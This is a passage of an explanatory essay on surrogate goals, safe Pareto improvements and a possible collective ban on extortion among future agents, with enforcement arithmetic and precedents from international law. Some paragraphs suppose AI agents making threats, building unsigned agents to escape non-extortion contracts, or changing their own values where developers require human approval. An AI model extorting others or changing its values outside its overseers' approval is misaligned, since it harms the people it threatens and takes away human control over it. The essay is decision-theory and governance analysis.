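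An agent might also drop its surrogate goal. If nobody would ever make the platinum sphere except as a threat, the agent can avoid such threats by no longer minding the sphere, or by adopting another surrogate goal to deflect threats from the first. One of Baumann's readers suggested choosing something that sometimes happens anyway and is easy to prevent, so that the agent has a reason to keep caring about it. Baumann proposes making the agent value keeping its goals unchanged. Agents that follow whatever rule would have been best to adopt from the start wouldn't need a new goal, because they could act as though they had one.

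### Agreeing on an improvement

Two sides may both want a safe Pareto improvement and still disagree about which one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size, from three options per player to nine. Contracts like the one for chicken made many more improvements possible when the players could also pay each other. But payments made it harder to agree on one, because the players could shift the gains from one side to the other. Improvements that change the goals of the players' representatives, as surrogate goals do, tended to be easier to agree on.

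*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes renegotiation, in which each side keeps its original demand but also names outcomes it would accept if the demands clash. Suppose A demands 50 per cent of some resource, B demands 80 per cent, and B will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. DiGiovanni explains that each side can avoid rewarding stubbornness by accepting only fallback outcomes that leave the other no better off than if the other had conceded everything. A would then get 20 per cent, B would get 50, and they would waste the remaining 30. As with Yudkowsky's rule for different ideas of fairness, this is much better than disaster, and neither side gains by refusing to concede.

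Under three assumptions, each side would choose to take part in a surrogate-goal arrangement. Both sides must commit without seeing what the other has done, and each must be able to check how the other would have behaved in different circumstances. They must also expect that someone who refuses to take part won't bargain harder as a result. DiGiovanni treats all three as open problems.

Making conflict less harmful may also lead people to demand more, just as insurance can make people careless. DiGiovanni considers two possible safeguards. The first requires a party to demand what it would if the other side hadn't joined the scheme. The second requires it to demand what it would have if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't join. Someone who demands 60 per cent from everybody, but would have demanded 50 had they known that the other side would stay out, satisfies the first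 but not the second. Researchers haven't settled whether both are necessary.

The second safeguard matters for anyone who hopes to escape extortion entirely. Baumann suggests adopting a surrogate goal before committing never to pay, or trying anything else that would hurt extorters, so that any punishment falls on the surrogate. This could help the people who find refusal hardest, because refusing would no longer lead to the harm they dread. But C accepts the substitute only because K will go on paying as often as before. If C expects K to start refusing once the surrogate goal is in place, C will keep threatening the original harm.

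Oesterheld has raised a related question about safe Pareto improvements in general. They are better for everyone than how the parties would otherwise have bargained, but a party might do even better with a third strategy. For example, K might prefer never to pay, if it could convince C that it wouldn't.

Early decisions could also rule out surrogate goals. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who, as a sensible precaution against misbehaviour, forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The developers could add an exception for that case, but only if they anticipated it. The Center on Long-Term Risk estimates that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers work on safe Pareto improvements.

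## A collective ban on extortion among future agents

A surrogate goal spares K the harm, but C still collects its 15 units. K can keep those units only if C stops making threats. People, states or AIs with different values might agree to forbid extortion and punish anyone who tries it. This ban would penalise making the threat, unlike a ban on ransom payments, which penalises victims who give in.

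### Who would sign

The case for agreement is that extortion destroys value on balance. *Factors of extortion scenarios* argues that the average agent therefore has an interest in making threats more difficult, as long as it doesn't know whether it will make or receive them.

Suppose C demands 15 units from K. One time in five, K refuses and C carries out the threat, in which case C loses 10 units and K suffers a harm as bad as losing 40. On average, C gains 10 units and K loses 20. An agent with an even chance of being in either position would lose 5 on average, so it should want a ban. It should oppose one only if it expects to be the extorter more than two times in three.

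The case for a ban rests almost entirely on threats that go wrong. If K always paid, C would gain exactly what K lost, and for an agent equally likely to be either, a ban would save only the effort that both sides put into making threats and guarding against them. Other remedies can therefore weaken support for a ban. With a perfect surrogate goal, K would lose 12 on average instead of 20, and agents would oppose the ban once they expected to be the extorter 55 per cent of the time.

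Uncertainty about who will be the extorter may not last. In *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a post about bargains people might strike before AI matches human abilities, finm (2026) points out that some deals are possible only while the outcome is unknown. A homeowner and an insurer can both gain from a policy before lightning strikes the house, but not afterwards. The same reasoning favours signing a ban early, although an early ban would also fix a definition of extortion before anyone had thought hard about it.

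However, much of the uncertainty has already gone. Being struck by lightning is a matter of luck, but people can often tell from their own values whether they are more likely to make threats or receive them. Bob knows that he cares about animals, and Alice knows that she doesn't, though they may still be unsure how their values will change or who will end up with more power.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that agents that expect others to reason as they do might refrain from extortion even without a ban. But C has no reason to refrain if it doesn't think that doing so makes anyone else more likely to refrain.

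An agent that is sure of being the extorter gains nothing from a ban, so the others would have to pay it to sign. Without a ban, C expects to gain 10 and K to lose 20, so a ban is worth 10 to them jointly. If they split that 10 equally, following Nash's solution, C ends up 15 better off than if it had never been able to threaten K, and K ends up 15 worse off. K would pay as much for the signature as it would have paid to meet the demand. The ban would stop threats from being carried out, but C would still profit from its leverage. For a permanent ban, K would have to pay for all the future rounds too, and paying extorters to sign would give others a reason to pose as extorters.

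### How large a penalty

If C does sign, the ban still has to make threats unprofitable. Suppose enforcers detect four in five threats, and each time make C return the 15 units and pay a fine. C keeps the money one time in five, so its average gain before fines is 3 units per threat. Since C pays the fine four times in five, the fine must exceed 3/0.8, or 3.75 units, to deter it. If the enforcers can't recover the money, the fine must exceed 15/0.8, or 18.75 units.

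| Chance of detection | Fine needed if C returns the money | Fine needed if C keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.75 | 18.75 |
| 50% | 15 | 30 |
| 20% | 60 | 75 |
| 10% | 135 | 150 |

C has only 50 units of its own, so no fine can deter it if the chance of detection is below about 23 per cent. Detection may well be that unlikely, because C can demand silence along with the money. K would give up 40 units to avoid the harm, so it will usually prefer to pay 15 and keep quiet, like the Italian families who negotiated with kidnappers in secret.

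Fines also fail to deter an extorter with little to lose. One that owned 3 units and could inflict the harm almost for free would gain 0.6 units on average by threatening K, even with an 80 per cent chance of being caught and losing everything it had. The same problem arises with an extorter that keeps its wealth where enforcers can't reach it. The one per cent minority that threatens to destroy the world is even harder to deter, since it has almost nothing to confiscate and might respond to punishment by carrying out the threat.

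Human courts can imprison criminals who have no money, but prison may not deter an AI with copies elsewhere. Another option is to make sure agents have something to lose. In *Superintelligence and Law*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to use contracts and courts as they cooperate and compete with others. If they could also own property, a court could seize it.

The calculation assumes that C cares only about its average gain. Tomasik describes agents that would rather gamble than settle, for example because they think a happy brain's value grows with the square of its size, though he thinks such agents are rare. If C valued resources in this way and demanded all of K's 50 units, the fine would have to exceed 25 units, twice the fine needed to deter an agent that cared only about its average gain.

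Enforcement works better if K sometimes refuses. Without a ban, K must refuse at least 60 per cent of the time to make C's threat unprofitable. If enforcers recover the money four times in five, refusing less than a quarter of the time is enough, even without fines.

### Who does the punishing

Unless the agents have a government above them, they will have to punish extorters themselves. Bob's counter-threat gave Alice more to lose by carrying out her threat, but it did nothing to her if he paid. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that a target could also punish an extorter for making the threat, whatever happens next. It warns that preparing such punishments may look just like preparing to extort, and that being willing to use them may escalate a conflict until both sides do very badly.

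Scrupulous agents may also hesitate to do what they have threatened. Finkelstein (2022), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to threaten a harm to prevent a wrong, even when inflicting that harm would not be. For example, a military commander may threaten disproportionate retaliation, though carrying it out would ordinarily be impermissible. Agents who acted on this view would be bluffing when they made such threats, and C would know that if it could read their code.

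Punishing an extorter also uses up some of the punisher's own resources. Suppose that ten agents like K can each destroy 2 of C's units by spending half a unit. If all ten do so whenever C extorts 15 units from one of them, C loses 20 units, more than it gained. Together the ten spend 5 units to deter a loss of 15. But once C has the 15 units, each of the ten would rather save its half unit and leave the punishment to the others. The punishment still works if two hold back, since C then loses 16 units, but it fails if three do.

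They could agree to punish anyone who holds back, but each would prefer to leave that job to others too. They could instead fund a common police force, which would need enough power to punish C and might use that power for extortion.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* predicts that the agents most vulnerable to extortion will contribute most to enforcing a ban, because they benefit most. If these agents spent one per cent of their wealth on enforcement each year and everyone else spent nothing, after a century they would have about 37 per cent of what they would otherwise have had. K had about 35 per cent left after losing 10 per cent to extortion ten times. Voluntary enforcement could therefore select against caring almost as strongly as extortion does, unless the callous agents paid their share.

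Free-riding can also hurt the extorter. Suppose Alice's button would destroy $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob, and she demands $100 from each. Each can hope the others will pay enough to satisfy her, and anyone who pays may still lose $1,000 because someone else refused. Bob might therefore become harder to extort if he could split himself into ten agents, as an AI perhaps could. But if Alice had a separate button for each agent and they didn't coordinate, she could threaten them one at a time. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that ransomware may be an example of this.

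### Allies

People who share K's values have a stronger reason to punish C, because the harm hurts them too. It matters how much K's values overlap with those of powerful agents, so one powerful ally may be worth more than many weak ones. K could try to win allies by persuading others to care about the same things. *Factors of extortion scenarios* calls this at best a weak argument for moral advocacy, since extorters are more likely to target a value if more people hold it.

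Allies may object either to extortion in general or to the particular harm threatened. If most people hate cruelty to animals, they will want to stop Alice from mistreating hens whatever her reason, including revenge, but if most are indifferent to animals, Bob has to rely on their objection to extortion. Agents with rare values therefore need a general ban more than others do.

Callous agents might support a general ban too. A collector who loves only porcelain is easy to threaten, and a rival of C's has reason to worry if C grows richer at K's expense. Their support would be less reliable than Dana's, because it would last only as long as they felt at risk.

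### What counts as extortion

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system that reliably prevented value-destroying threats would be both acceptable to everyone and stable. Laws today forbid blackmail, and most legal systems recognize duress, which covers contracts that people sign unwillingly or because they had no reasonable alternative. But the law still allows some threats to destroy what others value, which suggests to them that the line may be very hard to draw objectively.

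One difficulty with a ban is that blackmail law usually concerns harm to the victim, so Alice could argue that mistreating her own hens does nothing to Bob. But blackmail law already forbids some threats to do legal things. Revealing a secret is often legal, and so is asking for money, but demanding money to keep the secret is usually a crime. A law could therefore forbid Alice's demand even where cages are legal, though she could get round it by buying the cages and waiting for Bob to make her an offer.

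Whoever defines extortion also decides who bears the loss. In the earlier example, a farmer cages hens for profit and would stop for 15 units, while stopping is worth 40 to K. If people like K are in the majority, they can call the farmer's price extortion and make her stop for nothing. If farmers are in the majority, they can call it extortion when Bob threatens to stop buying from anyone who uses cages. Forethought raises the related concern that a majority could ban things it cares little about but a minority values highly, and compares this with laws against MDMA and psychedelic drugs. A majority could even threaten to pass such a ban.

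The ban might also fail to protect those who need it most. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that human societies recognise animals' legal rights only where human values favour them. AIs could have a working legal system among themselves that did no more for people than ours does for animals. An agent could then threaten people to extort money from someone who cared about them, and the law would treat the threat much as ours treats Alice's use of hens.

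### Threats between states

States already have a ban of this kind. The UN Charter of 1945 forbids members to threaten or use force against one another. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the Charter's principles. The Charter corresponds to the ban in the model, and the Convention to the rule that C must return the money.

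Both rules mainly cover armed force. At the conference that drafted the Convention, a group of mostly African, Asian and Latin American states wanted it to cover treaties obtained by economic or political pressure too. Western states objected that this was too vague and would cast doubt on many treaties. The conference settled for a declaration condemning such pressure, so a state can usually still bargain by threatening to ruin its neighbour's economy.

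Courts have been reluctant to find that a state broke these rules. In 1973, the International Court of Justice dismissed Iceland's suggestion that the Royal Navy had pressured it into a fishing agreement with Britain, because Iceland had offered no evidence. In 1986, the court found that American military exercises near Nicaragua were not an illegal threat. In 1996, it ruled that threatening force is illegal if using that force would be, which is stricter than Finkelstein's view of the commander. But it declined to judge the policy of nuclear deterrence.

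In 2007, an arbitration tribunal ruled that Suriname had made an illegal threat seven years earlier, when its navy boats ordered an oil rig working under a licence from Guyana out of disputed waters. The tribunal awarded Guyana no compensation, so the ruling would not have deterred anyone who cared only about money.

The rules are hardest to enforce against the most powerful states. In late 2021, Russia massed troops near Ukraine while demanding that NATO rule out further expansion. It invaded in February 2022 and vetoed a Security Council resolution condemning the invasion. Like an extorter whose wealth is out of reach, a permanent member can stop the Council, the main enforcer, from acting against it. Other states can still impose sanctions, as many did on Russia, but each would rather others bore the cost.

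Restitution has also depended more on power than on law. Czechoslovakia gave up its border regions in 1938 under threat of German invasion. It got them back because Germany lost the war. West Germany did not agree to treat the Munich Agreement as void until 1973.

The ban on conquest has a better record. After Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition drove it out within seven months. States have annexed whole countries much less often since 1945, though nuclear weapons and trade may explain this as well as the law does. Annexation is hard to hide and almost every state fears it, whereas threats are easier to deny and many states want to keep the option of making them. A ban among future agents would probably work best against harms that nearly all of them fear, but threats against animals are not among those harms.

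### Contracts and distance

Future agents might have better tools than states do for upholding a ban. If AI makes iron-clad contracts possible, as Forethought expects, each agent could bind itself never to extort, and others could read its code to check. But C could sign the contract and then build another agent that hadn't signed. The contract would have to cover everything its signatories created, and proving that no hidden agent exists is much harder than checking what a known program will do.

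Distance makes inspection harder. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies about 110 million light-years across. Delegates would be transmitted as signals. Those from the most distant galaxies would take 55 million years to arrive, and decisions would take as long to travel back. There might be time for 10,000 such rounds before the expansion of the universe pulled the galaxies too far apart. The factions could send inspectors to one another's galaxies, but local rulers might destroy them, and the congress would have no sure way of finding out.

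Delay also weakens punishment. A round of Tomasik's congress would take about 100,000 years in the Milky Way. If C discounted the future by just 0.001 per cent a year, it would give a penalty 100,000 years away only about 37 per cent of its full weight. To deter the demand for 15 units, the fine on top of the returned money would have to be about 36 units instead of 3.75.

But distance hampers extorters too. A demand sent across the supercluster would take as long to arrive as a fine, and so would the reply. The main danger would therefore come from neighbours, and Tomasik's best answer to the inspection problem suits this case. If every galaxy contained a mixture of factions, they could keep one another in check locally without waiting for a distant congress. The risk is that one faction might eliminate the rest in some galaxies before anyone elsewhere knew.

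Tomasik also suggests reaching a compromise before anyone leaves Earth. The factions could divide up the universe, or all spread the same agreed mixture of what they value. Dividing it up would leave K with no say over what happened in C's galaxies. Spreading a mixture would avoid this and prevent any faction from taking more than its share, but it assumes that the settlers' goals will stay fixed for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard to achieve.

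### Leverage that survives a ban

Even a ban that worked perfectly would not stop resources from moving to agents who care less. Suppose K would give up 40 units to have some animals rescued, and only C can rescue them, at a cost of 10 units that it wouldn't otherwise spend. This is honest trade with a total gain of 30 units. Nash's rule gives each side 15, so K pays C 25 units.

| | C's resources | K's resources | K's position by its own values |
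|---|---|---|---|
| No deal and no threat | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| K pays C's extortion demand | 65 | 35 | 35 |
| K pays C for the rescue | 65 | 25 | 65 |

K is much better off after the rescue than after the extortion, and it could have refused the deal without losing anything. Yet it has fewer resources left to influence the future than if C had extorted it. This effect depends on C being the only possible rescuer. If several agents could do the work, competition would push the price down towards 10 units, and K would keep nearly 40.

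A ban might also reward agents who are worse than callous. Suppose the law forbids only threats that would leave the threatener worse off if carried out. The slightly cruel agent would still get 70.5 units, as with the equilibrium fallback, while C would stay at 50. Selection would then favour agents who enjoy cruelty or profit from it. Forbidding the harm itself would avoid this, but only if enough powerful agents objected to the harm.

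Some agents would never agree to a ban. An arms race between two ordinary rivals is wasteful for both, so they could agree to limit it. But the "locusts" in Carlsmith's talk might love building weapons, in which case pointing out the waste would not persuade them to sign a treaty.

The talk also lists disadvantages of good values that are unrelated to threats. Agents who don't mind if their successors want something else can save the resources that others use to keep their values stable. Some values may be easier to spread by persuasion, and agents who never ask whether a strategy is wrong may move faster than those who do. Carlsmith says the classic answer is to prevent or constrain the competition itself. That would take much more power over other agents than a ban on threats.

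If such differences let callous agents grow one percentage point a year faster than K, their wealth relative to K's would rise 2.7-fold in a century even under a perfect ban. If K instead grew one point faster because it was more patient and saved more, its relative wealth would rise by the same factor, and under the ban it would no longer have to pay C out of its savings.
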